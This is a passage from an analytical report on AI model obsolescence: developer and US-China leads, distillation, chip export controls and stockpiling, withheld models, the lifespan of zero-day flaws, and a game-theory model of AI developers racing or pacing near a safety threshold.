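| 80% | 35% | 48% |
| 140% | 31% | 73% |

When the business expects little progress, waiting is better than installing unless the installed system captures about two thirds of that progress. Faster progress makes installing more attractive relative to waiting, because even a fairly rigid system gains something. It improves the case for a pilot even more, because the skills a business learns from one are worth more when the next models are much better. In this example, rapid obsolescence is mainly a reason to experiment before committing, and only a weak reason to do nothing. A wider range of outcomes around the same average forecast also makes waiting and piloting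 more valuable, but doesn't change the value of installing now.

Tewari chose the numbers to illustrate the model, so the percentages aren't estimates for real companies. The model treats flexibility as free, although building a system that works with several suppliers takes extra time and money. It also mostly ignores competition. A business whose rivals already use AI may lose customers while it waits, which would lower the ρ it needs.

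Developers earn less from the current model when customers are cautious, because a pilot uses far fewer tokens than a full installation. A developer can persuade customers to commit sooner by making upgrades easy, but this may also make it easier for them to switch to a rival's model.

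## Whether developers and countries keep a lead that their models lose

A company can stay at the top for much longer than any of its models. Of the 17 models that took first place on Epoch AI's index between February 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI made 12, Anthropic three and Google two. The models that have led since then also came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The table covers the period from February 29, 2024, when GPT-4 lost first place, to June 9, 2026, when Claude Fable 5 took first place under Epoch AI's revised scores.

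| Company | Days in first place | Share of the time | Longest unbroken spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 662 | 80% | 216 days |
| Anthropic | 124 | 15% | 84 days |
| Google | 45 | 5% | 23 days |

OpenAI had lost first place four times before Fable 5 and regained it within twelve weeks each time. After Fable 5, it didn't regain first place until the autumn.

Other developers were only months behind. To compare countries, Epoch AI takes a follower's best model and finds the last day when the leading model was no more than one point better. Applying that rule to companies in mid-June 2026 gives these lags:

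| Developer | Best score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 161.0 | 0 |
| Google | 155.1 | 3.4 |
| Meta | 154.6 | 4.3 |
| xAI | 154.3 | 4.3 |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | 6.1 |
| Z.ai | 152.7 | 6.1 |
| Moonshot | 151.4 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek | 149.7 | 6.9 |

A developer's lag tends to grow between its releases and then drop suddenly. Google was level with the leader in February, fell more than three months behind by June, and was within a few points again in October. Anthropic stayed within three months of the leader throughout the first half of 2026.

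Meta recovered from much further behind. On April 7, 2026, its best model on the index was a year old and almost 19 months behind the frontier. The next day it released Muse Spark, which cut the lag to two months. The French developer Mistral fell further behind, with its lag growing from between two and four months in July 2024 to nearly eight months in May 2025. Unlike Mistral, Meta has a huge advertising business to pay for another attempt. Two companies are weak evidence, but they suggest that a developer's financial advantage lasts longer than its models' place in the rankings.

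### The gap between China and the United States

First place on the index changed hands 13 times from 2023 to the end of 2025, but Epoch AI found that every model that held it came from the United States. Chinese models were 7 months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

By the same rule, the lag in 2026 was 5.7 months in late January, 5.0 on April 20 and 6.1 in mid-June. It fell to 4.4 months or less on July 16, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. These figures have no clear trend, but all are below the earlier average.

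That comparison with earlier years is shaky, because Epoch AI has revised its scores. The changes shortened the lag on the last day of 2025 from 8.5 months to 4.8 months, mostly by raising DeepSeek-V3.2's score by two points.

In May, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. It used nine benchmarks, including two with questions that developers couldn't have trained on. Open-weight models, which include most of the leading Chinese ones, tend to do worse on unseen questions, so the true lag may be longer than the index suggests.

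Other sources give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates of 9% in May and 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of around 3% by October.

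A percentage gap means little on a scale with an arbitrary zero. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index when the leader had 162.5, a gap of 3.2%. If Epoch AI added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would shrink to 0.4%, but Kimi K3 would still be 4.4 months behind.

Stanford's 2.7% figure comes from the Arena ratings. If the top rating is about 1,500, that is a gap of about 40 points. Frontier models were gaining about 80 points a year when Epoch AI last measured this, so 40 points is about six months of progress, and the same gap can be described as "effectively closed" or "six months behind."

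The lag also depends on the skill. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, argued that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag no longer held. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks. That finding is somewhat uncertain because CAISI, the American tester, based the model's score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

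China keeps its place even if one or two of its AI companies fail. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts the dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models with the three American companies competing at the frontier.

By Epoch AI's scores, nine models in turn became the best in China between July 2025 and July 2026. They came from Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and each one replaced a model from a different company. China keeps its position even as its leading company changes, whereas in the United States a few companies keep theirs. Having many developers makes China more resilient, but it may also be a disadvantage because they have to share scarce chips.

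### Computing power, know-how and data

Some of the assets behind a developer's models last much longer than others. Computing power probably lasts longest. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Even if a follower doubled its computing power relative to the leader's every year, it would need more than three years to close a tenfold gap.

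Epoch AI guesses that the gap in computing power between the two countries has stayed about the same, and that this is why Chinese models haven't fallen further behind. It doesn't expect the gap in capability to narrow much over the next two or three years, partly because of export controls, but it calls its evidence limited. Chinese chips are also improving, and Gul points out that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model without any Nvidia hardware.

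Knowledge of a particular method spreads much faster. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Reasoning models also spread within months.

SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading developer makes an advance and pulls ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. SemiAnalysis counts three such eras so far: early scaling, reasoning and agents. Even a complete leak of the leader's methods wouldn't remove the lag, because a follower still needs time to train its own model. If training takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve.

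The people who find new methods are harder to copy. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But staff also take what they know to their next employer, so good pay does more to help a company keep making discoveries than to keep rivals from learning about them.

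There is much less evidence about private data. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that once rivals have similar models, armed forces will gain an edge from fresh data about the places where they operate. If freshness matters that much, such data must lose value quickly. A record of how a company's customers correct its model's code might stay useful for longer. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly either kind of data loses value.

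### Customers who can leave and bills that can't

AI models lose customers quickly. Tunguz reports that between a high single-digit percentage and about 40% of customers still use a model five months after they start. The table converts his figures into half-lives, assuming that customers leave at a constant rate and that the low end is 8%.

| Product | Customers left after five months | Half-life |
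|---|---|---|
| Business software | 90% | 33 months |
| Facebook and Instagram | 80% | 16 months |
| AI model, best groups of customers | 40% | 3.8 months |
| AI model, low end | 8% | 1.4 months |

The figures for models come from OpenRouter, where switching takes little effort. They also measure loyalty to a model rather than to its developer. Someone who moves from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 counts as leaving GPT-5 but is still OpenAI's customer. Developers therefore probably keep customers longer than the table suggests.

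Anthropic's contracts don't guarantee that, though. Herrera and Kahn (2026) report in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

Anthropic has much less freedom, because it must pay for much of the computing power it has ordered, no matter how little its customers use. In June, those customers had committed to spend about $10.8 billion, about 2% of the $475 billion minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend on cloud computing.

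So far Anthropic's rapid growth has more than made up for the risk. It is also offering discounts to customers who sign multiyear contracts with a minimum spend. But a developer that has committed to years of spending can't safely let its models fall behind, because a better model from a rival could take away revenue within months while the bills continued.

Established distribution can soften this. A company with a popular app can offer its users a new model on the day of release, before they look elsewhere. Companies without that advantage can still find users quickly. Xiaomi released its first MiMo model in 2025, and within twelve months the series had nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter. LongCat 2.0 reached the site's top three in the month of its release. Buyers on OpenRouter choose a model for each job, so these cases show little about people who open ChatGPT out of habit.

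### How a lead leaks through distillation

Distillation lets a follower copy some of what a model can do by training on a large number of its answers, without having its weights or knowing how its developer built it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to Claude, and Elbaum describes millions of requests from thousands of fraudulent accounts.

Distilling a model doesn't take much data. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into several smaller models, which show what carries over from R1. Model sizes here count the parameters a model uses for each token.

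| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, small | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's ability on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, but it scored only a little above the 25% expected from guessing on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Distilled models also tend to do worse outside the tests that their developers had in mind. Distillation can't replace reinforcement learning, so a follower still has to build its own practice tasks and train on them. The follower also can't copy a model that its developer keeps private.

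A follower also needs a good model to start from. Elbaum compares a 2023 Stanford project that cost $600 with Meta's Llama, which cost $82,000 to train. The Stanford team started with Llama and trained it further on answers from an OpenAI model, so the $600 was on top of the $82,000 Meta had already spent.

Epoch AI thinks distillation can save a follower several times the computing power, though probably not ten times. A simple formula turns that saving into months. Suppose the leader has k times as much computing power as the follower, distillation makes the follower's computing power go s times as far, and the leader's effective computing power grows by a factor of E each year. If both use the same methods,

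lag in years = ln(k/s) / ln E.

In this example, k is 10. If the leader's computing power grows fourfold a year and better algorithms make it three times as productive, E is 4 × 3 = 12.

| Saving from distillation, s | Lag |
|---|---|
| None | 11.1 months |
| 3-fold | 5.8 months |
| 5-fold | 3.3 months |
| 10-fold | 0 |

A threefold saving gives a lag close to the one between China and the United States in 2026. The match may be partly coincidence, since the growth rates are rough estimates and followers don't know all the leader's methods. But the calculation shows how distillation could halve the lag even if a follower does most of the work itself.

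Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". In November, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) described a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

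Elbaum sides mostly with the official. He argues that Chinese developers have too few chips to discover frontier capabilities by trial and error, so distillation very likely accounts for a significant part of their progress. He admits that measuring its share would be complex, and he argues by ruling out other explanations, which is weaker than direct evidence. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* attributes more of the progress to Chinese developers' own researchers, computing power and base models. In its account, distillation mainly shortens the expensive last stretch between a strong model and one near the frontier.

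Sequoia's version fits the evidence best. Distillation could supply a small part of a model's ability and still explain much of why it is close to the leader. But it can explain why the gap has narrowed only if it has become more effective over time, because a constant saving would produce a constant lag. Reuters' finding about more sophisticated methods suggests that it has, but doesn't show how much difference those methods made.

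A successful crackdown on distillation would be a better test. By the formula, ending all distillation would raise the lag from about six months to eleven. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag could reach nine months, though export controls would contribute to that as well as a crackdown.

### First place and the leading group

Models lose first place within weeks, but the same companies stay near the top for years. This supports the first view in one respect, because holding first place doesn't seem to be what keeps a company near the top. Google led for only 45 days in more than two years and is still close to the frontier. OpenAI led for most of that time, yet Anthropic overtook it. Companies seem to keep their positions mainly through money, chips and staff, which they can have without being first. A comparison of only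 three companies can suggest this but not establish it.

Staying close to the leader seems valuable, as the second view holds, and the companies that manage it keep releasing better models. But some companies face more pressure to continue than others. Meta fell more than a year and a half behind and could afford to return. Anthropic has customers who can leave and hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments, so a delay of that length might ruin it.

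The third view predicts that a leader will eventually pull away. There is no sign of this yet in public models, where the lag between the United States and China hasn't grown in 2026. But if the frontier is speeding up, the same lag may mean a wider gap in ability. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that open models are always catching up because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

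The lag has also stayed short under conditions that the leaders could change. Followers can distil a model only because its developer sells access to it. If a developer used its best model mainly for its own research and didn't release it, rivals would have no answers to copy.

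## Whether obsolescence discourages stockpiling chips, models and software flaws

Keeping a model private stops rivals from copying its answers, but the model loses value every month. If depreciation is fast enough, hoarding of any kind should be a bad idea, because the owner would do better to use or sell the asset now and get a newer version later if needed.

The argument that obsolescence discourages stockpiling depends on a newer version being available and on the asset being useless to its owner while it is off the market. Chip buyers can't always count on getting a newer version, because a government may ban the sale, and a developer can use a model without selling it. The argument works better for secret software flaws, and AI seems to be making it stronger there.

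### A fixed stock of chips

Suppose a country stops buying AI chips while the world's stock grows by 50% a year. After two years the world has 1.5² = 2.25 times as much computing power, so the country has 1/2.25, or 44%, of its original share, even if none of its chips has failed.

Recent growth has been much faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, measured by performance.

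| Yearly growth of the world's stock | Share kept after one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 64% | 41% |
| 50% | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| 200%, as in 2025 | 33% | 11% | 1% |

A bigger stockpile doesn't help for long. A country that starts with double falls below the share it needs after 20 months if the world's stock grows by 50% a year, and after less than eight months at the 2025 rate.

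### Why companies stockpile chips anyway

Chinese companies nevertheless rushed to buy Nvidia's H20 in early 2025, when they expected the United States to restrict it. According to a Nikkei Asia report republished by KrASIA, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked for about a million of the chips, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. One source put the rush orders at more than $12 billion. The US government began requiring an export licence in April, after Nvidia had shipped several billion dollars' worth. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* gives a higher total for first-quarter Chinese orders, at least $16 billion.

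The H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American export controls, was already obsolete. By KrASIA's figures, it had a tenth of the H100's computing power for training and a fifth of its capability for inference, though Heim and Huang rate it more highly for inference that needs a lot of memory. But Chinese buyers couldn't legally import an H100, so they had to compare the H20 with whatever they could get after a ban.

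A simple calculation shows how expected scarcity can outweigh depreciation. Suppose a company will need a chip in a year's time. The cost of the same performance halves about every 21 months, so without a ban it will then cost about 67% of today's price. If a ban has probability q and would multiply the later cost by k, buying now is cheaper on average when

0.67 × (1 − q + qk) > 1, or roughly q(k − 1) > 0.49.

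If a ban would triple the cost, a one-in-four chance of a ban is enough to justify buying a year early. The H20 restriction seemed much more likely than that. An executive at a leading Chinese technology company told Nikkei Asia that people across the industry had expected it.

The calculation also assumes that the chip sits idle for the year, though it rarely has to. Chips lose value mostly through obsolescence, so storing one preserves little of its value and gives up a year of use. Tencent was adding DeepSeek's model to its WeChat app at the time and needed the computing power immediately. Much of this "stockpiling" was therefore early buying rather than hoarding.

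A buyer with too many chips may also be able to sell some. The Chinese outlet Caijing reported that ByteDance had built up $13.7 billion worth of chips and sold some to its rivals Tencent and Alibaba (Chen, *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*). ByteDance called the report untrue.

### Controls that take effect slowly

A ban on chip sales does little at first because buyers keep the chips they already have. Heim and Huang wrote in early 2025 that China was still running data centres from before the restrictions, and that the real test of the restrictions would come when China had to upgrade or expand those centres.

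In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, the Washington research organisation CSIS attributes DeepSeek's success partly to chips bought before export controls covered them. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first controls. Nvidia then got round those controls by selling slightly modified chips. Former officials told CSIS that the US government understood the problem by December 2022, but it didn't close the gap until October 2023.

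| Date | American restriction | What Chinese companies turned to |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A100 and H100 | The modified A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | A800 and H800 | The H20, and smuggled H100s |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | Stockpiles, and more chips abroad |
| November 2026 | Licence needed for large-scale remote access | Not yet clear |

Buyers benefit most from delays like these when they can anticipate the next restriction. A sudden ban would leave less time to stock up, though it would also give other countries less time to adopt matching rules.

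A developer with a fixed stock of chips can still progress by adopting better training methods. CSIS cites Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and computing resources grow 4.6-fold, for a combined 13.8-fold. If progress follows the logarithm of that product, a developer with no new chips but all the latest methods advances at ln 3 / ln 13.8, or 42%, of the frontier's speed and falls another seven months behind each year. If Davidson is right that some methods help mainly in large training runs, it falls behind faster.

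China's lag hasn't grown like that, probably in part because its developers kept getting new computing power. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Trade data are consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips through Malaysia, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. So the steady lag doesn't show that a stockpile alone would have kept China from falling further behind.

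Chipmaking equipment is more useful to stockpile than finished chips. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a US Senate subcommittee that buyers can potentially stockpile or smuggle finished chips, while a full set of equipment provides production capacity for years. A stockpile of chips provides a fixed amount of computing power, which soon becomes small compared with the rest of the world's. A factory keeps adding computing power, although its chips may also fall further behind the best. Chhabra says the United States and its allies tightened equipment controls too slowly to prevent stockpiling. He is head of national security at Anthropic, which benefits from controls on its Chinese rivals, but that doesn't affect whether his argument about equipment is sound.

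### Rented chips

Nobody can stockpile rented computing power. A customer can store what it makes with rented chips, such as trained models and training data, but it loses access to the chips when the lease ends. A restriction on renting is therefore likely to reduce computing power much sooner than a restriction on sales, which leaves buyers with the chips they already own.

The United States introduced such a restriction on November 19, 2026. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had needed licences to receive advanced chips since November 2023, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out. But Chinese companies could still rent chips. BIS (2026), the US export control agency, says the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

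Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (an official measure of chip speed), or roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also extends licence requirements to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

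The Chinese developer Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot needs more chips than before because its next main model will reportedly be much larger than Kimi K3 (Chen, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, July 2026).

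Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind the frontier at its release. If every major model arrived that far behind and Moonshot released nothing in between, its average lag would be 7.4 months with a release every six months and 10.4 months with one a year. Smaller updates would shorten both lags, but a developer short of chips might release models that are further behind to start with. The rule may not cause the complete cut-off in Moonshot's forecast, since the government can grant licences and companies can rent below the threshold.

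The Business Times also reports that another Chinese developer, Z.ai, has missed its November target for GLM-5.5. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Chinese models can be late for reasons other than a shortage of chips.

The 90-day period gives Chinese customers a strong reason to use as much rented computing power as they can while they have it. A developer could bring forward a large training run or generate training data for later. So the prospect of losing access can speed up development for a few months before the loss slows it down.

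The rule doesn't remove the overseas chips from the world's supply either. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have started approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. CSIS similarly argued that, during a shortage, the chips Nvidia can't sell in China go to other customers, mostly in the United States. The leader then gains computing power as the follower loses it.

### Models that developers keep private

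A finished model seems like the worst thing to store, because its market price falls so quickly. The cost of waiting follows from the earlier formula for a model's lifetime profit. If gross profit would start at G a month and halve every h months, whether or not the model is on sale, a delay of t months costs

(G × h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−t/h)).

The table shows a three-month delay for a model that would start by earning $200 million a month.

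| Half-life of profit | Lifetime profit if released now | Lost by waiting three months | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $577 million | $373 million | 65% |
| 6 months | $1.73 billion | $507 million | 29% |
| 12 months | $3.46 billion | $551 million | 16% |

When models become obsolete faster, a developer that withholds one loses a larger *share* of its profit but a smaller *amount*, because there was less profit to lose. If withholding the model brings a fixed benefit, such as slowing a rival down, the developer then gives up less profit to get it. The argument against hoarding implies the opposite.

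A developer still has reason to withhold a model only if withholding brings some benefit that selling access would prevent. Wanting to use the model for research isn't enough by itself, because the developer can use it internally while selling access.

The number of chips is limited, though. In the GPT-5 example, OpenAI spent about $4 billion on inference, compared with $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release. If it had stopped serving customers, it could have used the chips to expand its research by up to 80%, but would have given up about $6 billion in revenue. Few developers could afford that for long. A developer that keeps only its newest model private loses less revenue but also frees fewer chips, because customers go on using the older models.

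Heim and Huang point out that secrecy also keeps useful training data from rivals, since developers use models like OpenAI's o1 to produce data for later ones. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are moving away from open release and keeping their best models to themselves.

If a lead is worth $50 million a month, as in the first view's example, a developer would need to gain seven to eleven extra months of lead to make up for the three-month delays in the table, which is a lot to expect. Private use is therefore worth more than sales mainly when it speeds up research enough to produce a lasting lead, or when a release would do serious harm.

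The main concern about Anthropic's Mythos Preview was that its skill at finding software flaws could be used to cause harm. Bogaart and colleagues report that selected partners received the model in April 2026 through Project Glasswing and used it to find and fix flaws before the public release. The reason for such a delay weakens as partners fix more of the flaws the model can find, because the model becomes less useful to attackers.

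Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis' index in late October 2026, when only selected users could try it. A limited release lets a company demonstrate a lead while giving rivals fewer of the model's answers to copy. The company may also earn some income from the first users without releasing the model fully. If a developer instead keeps its best model secret, rivals can't judge how far ahead it is, which makes agreements between them harder.

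A developer can also refuse particular customers. In September 2025 Anthropic banned companies anywhere in the world majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions. Chhabra says the company put national security ahead of near-term profit. The ban should also make distillation harder, although people can evade it with fraudulent accounts.

### How long secret software flaws last

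A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Someone who finds one can report it, or keep it secret to use for spying or an attack. It becomes much less useful once the maker releases a fix, though it still works on machines without the fix.

Smeets, in *A Matter of Time*, argues that cyberweapons differ from other weapons because their ability to do damage is so temporary. How long it lasts depends on the flaw, how the attacker gets in, what the weapon does once inside, and the skill of the attacker and the defender. Smeets thinks this short lifespan favours great powers, presumably because they can keep replacing what they lose. He also suggests that it may explain why states have used cyberweapons less than tools for spying.

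Unused software flaws could last a long time, at least in the past. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study of more than 200 zero-days, estimated that they stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years (Ablon and Bogart, 2017). A quarter lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter more than 9.5 (SiliconANGLE, 2017).

These figures are close to a constant rate of loss. At a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years gives a half-life of 4.8 years (6.9 × ln 2), and a quarter of the flaws would last longer than 9.6 years. A secret flaw therefore held its value at least as well as an AI chip, whose rental price halves in three to four years. Smeets's argument can still be right, because an attack may reveal a flaw that would otherwise have stayed secret for years.

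The RAND estimate may be too high. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, whose company Exodus supplies zero-days, who says their average lifespan is closer to one year and the maximum about three. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls the dataset small and possibly unrepresentative. It adds that the study measured how often flaws became public, whereas critics of government secrecy worry more about a hostile state finding the same flaw and keeping it secret.

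The study's figures suggest that a government could hoard software flaws fairly safely, because outsiders had found only about 5.7% of a typical stockpile after a year. Lawfare concludes that if intelligence agencies see similar rates, reporting flaws promptly does relatively little good.

### How AI is shortening their life

AI has since made flaws much easier to find. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 flaws of high or critical severity. According to Bogaart and colleagues, that was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview. With the model's help, Firefox's monthly security fixes rose to almost 20 times their 2025 average.

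Neither figure measures how long secret flaws now last. Defenders may be clearing a backlog that will soon run out, or finding flaws that nobody had stockpiled. But a stockpile loses value when defenders find the flaws in it, and they are now searching much more thoroughly. If secret flaws became public 3.5 times as fast as in RAND's data, their half-life would fall from 4.8 years to 1.4 years, and at 20 times the old rate it would be about three months.

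A software flaw is less worth saving if it has a shorter life. Suppose a state could use a flaw now or save it for a crisis, when it would be worth ten times as much. Crises come at a rate of p = 0.1 a year, and flaws expire at a yearly rate d. The chance that a crisis comes before the flaw expires is p/(p + d), so waiting is worth 10p/(p + d) times as much as using the flaw now.

| Rate of expiry | d, per year | Chance that the crisis comes first | Value of waiting, compared with using it now |
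|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's average | 0.14 | 41% | 4.1 |
| 3.5 times as fast | 0.51 | 16% | 1.6 |
| 20 times as fast | 2.9 | 3% | 0.3 |

With these invented values, the state should use the flaw at once if its half-life is shorter than about nine months. This is the clearest case of depreciation discouraging hoarding, but the alternative to hoarding may be an attack or a spying operation that would otherwise not have happened. If two hostile states both hold flaws that will soon expire, each also has reason to fear that the other will act first.

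A state can also use a flaw before it expires by reporting it to the software's maker. Keeping the flaw secret is worth less if others will probably find it soon, and the state's own hospitals, banks and armed forces may run the same software. RAND's finding that flaws stay undiscovered for a long time had weakened the case for reporting them, but faster discovery strengthens it. This argument will be more persuasive to a state that cares more about defence than to one that mostly wants to attack.

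AI can also find new flaws to replace expired ones. Chhabra describes a 2025 spying campaign, which Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, where an AI agent found flaws in the targets' systems and did 80–90% of the tactical work. If new flaws are easy to find, a state has little reason to store old ones, and losing one puts it under less pressure to act. It will care more about having a model that can keep finding new ones.

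That advantage is also temporary, because in cybersecurity the best open-weight model matches the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Anthropic warns that if a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Whoever gets such a model first has a few months to exploit other people's software or repair their own. A country that depends heavily on software gains more from repairs, since they still protect it after rivals catch up.

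## Whether short leads make mutual restraint easier or harder

Instead of racing, developers could agree to slow capability growth to a speed that safety work can match, an approach called pacing. People disagree about whether short leads make this easier or harder.

Optimists argue that a leader gives up little by slowing down, because it would lose its lead within months anyway. Pessimists reply that a developer that does so loses its position within weeks, and that a rival could break an agreement and get ahead before anyone noticed.

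Much of the disagreement comes from people considering different cases. If every frontier developer stopped for six months, they would all restart in roughly the same order. If only one stopped, the best open-weight models would catch up with it. The hard part is getting racing developers to slow down together and then keep to it.

### Two developers and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two companies that care only about profit would pace without a government making them. Each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress, measured in years of progress at full speed.

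Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable company stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. The yearly rate of disaster, called the hazard, stays the same or rises as capability gets further ahead of safety.

Until then, a company with capability A whose rival has capability B earns

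profit = e^(αA − βB)

where α measures how much its own progress raises its profit, and β how much the rival's progress lowers it. If the company stops while the rival races, its profit falls at the rate β, which gives a half-life of ln 2 / β. So β is a depreciation rate. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, which means that both companies earn more when they improve together.

It's easiest to see when pacing pays if the hazard has a constant value λ above the threshold. Suppose the companies are tied at the threshold and earn 1 a year each. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. They discount future money at a rate r, and the chance of disaster acts like extra discounting, so racing forever is worth

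1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

If both pace, their profits grow only at g(α − β), but they face no disaster. Pacing forever is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger, which means

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the companies give up by slowing down. When the hazard isn't constant, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing worth the same amount.

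A higher β lowers this threshold. When each company's progress mostly cancels out the other's, neither gains much from racing, so they lose little by slowing down together. If α is 0.3 and g is 0.5, pacing is better only when the hazard is at least 12.5% a year with β at 0.05, 7.5% with β at 0.15, and 2.5% with β at 0.25.

With a higher β, the companies would also wait longer for safety research to catch up. Suppose they are already past the threshold, r is 0.3 and the hazard is 10%. With β at 0.15, a joint pause is worthwhile if safety research needs no more than about eight months to catch up. With β at 0.25, the limit is almost three years. If safety research needs longer than the limit, the companies do better by racing on despite the danger, so if they put off pacing for too long, they may no longer have a reason to do it.

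### Why a race can keep itself going

If a company expects its rival to race and the two are tied, it can't make anyone safer by slowing down, because the risk depends on the more capable company and the rival would take the lead. Only a company that is already ahead can reduce the risk by itself, and only until the rival catches up.

While such a leader paces, its own progress raises its profit at the rate gα and the rival's lowers it at the rate β. If the leader could stay ahead forever, pacing would be worth 1/(r − gα + β), compared with 1/(r + λ − α + β) for racing. Racing is at least as good when

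λ ≤ (1 − g)α.

β has dropped out. The rival races in both cases, so it does the same damage whatever the leader decides.

Below the first threshold, racing is the only stable outcome, meaning the only one where neither company gains by changing course alone. Above the second, a race can't last, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while. Between the two thresholds, racing and pacing are both stable. Both companies would earn more by pacing, but they may never reach that outcome.

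| α | β | Half-life of profit after stopping | Pacing is better above a hazard of | Racing can persist up to a hazard of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 14 years | 12.5% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 4.6 years | 7.5% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 2.8 years | 2.5% | 15% |
| 1.55 | 1.4 | 6 months | 7.5% | 78% |

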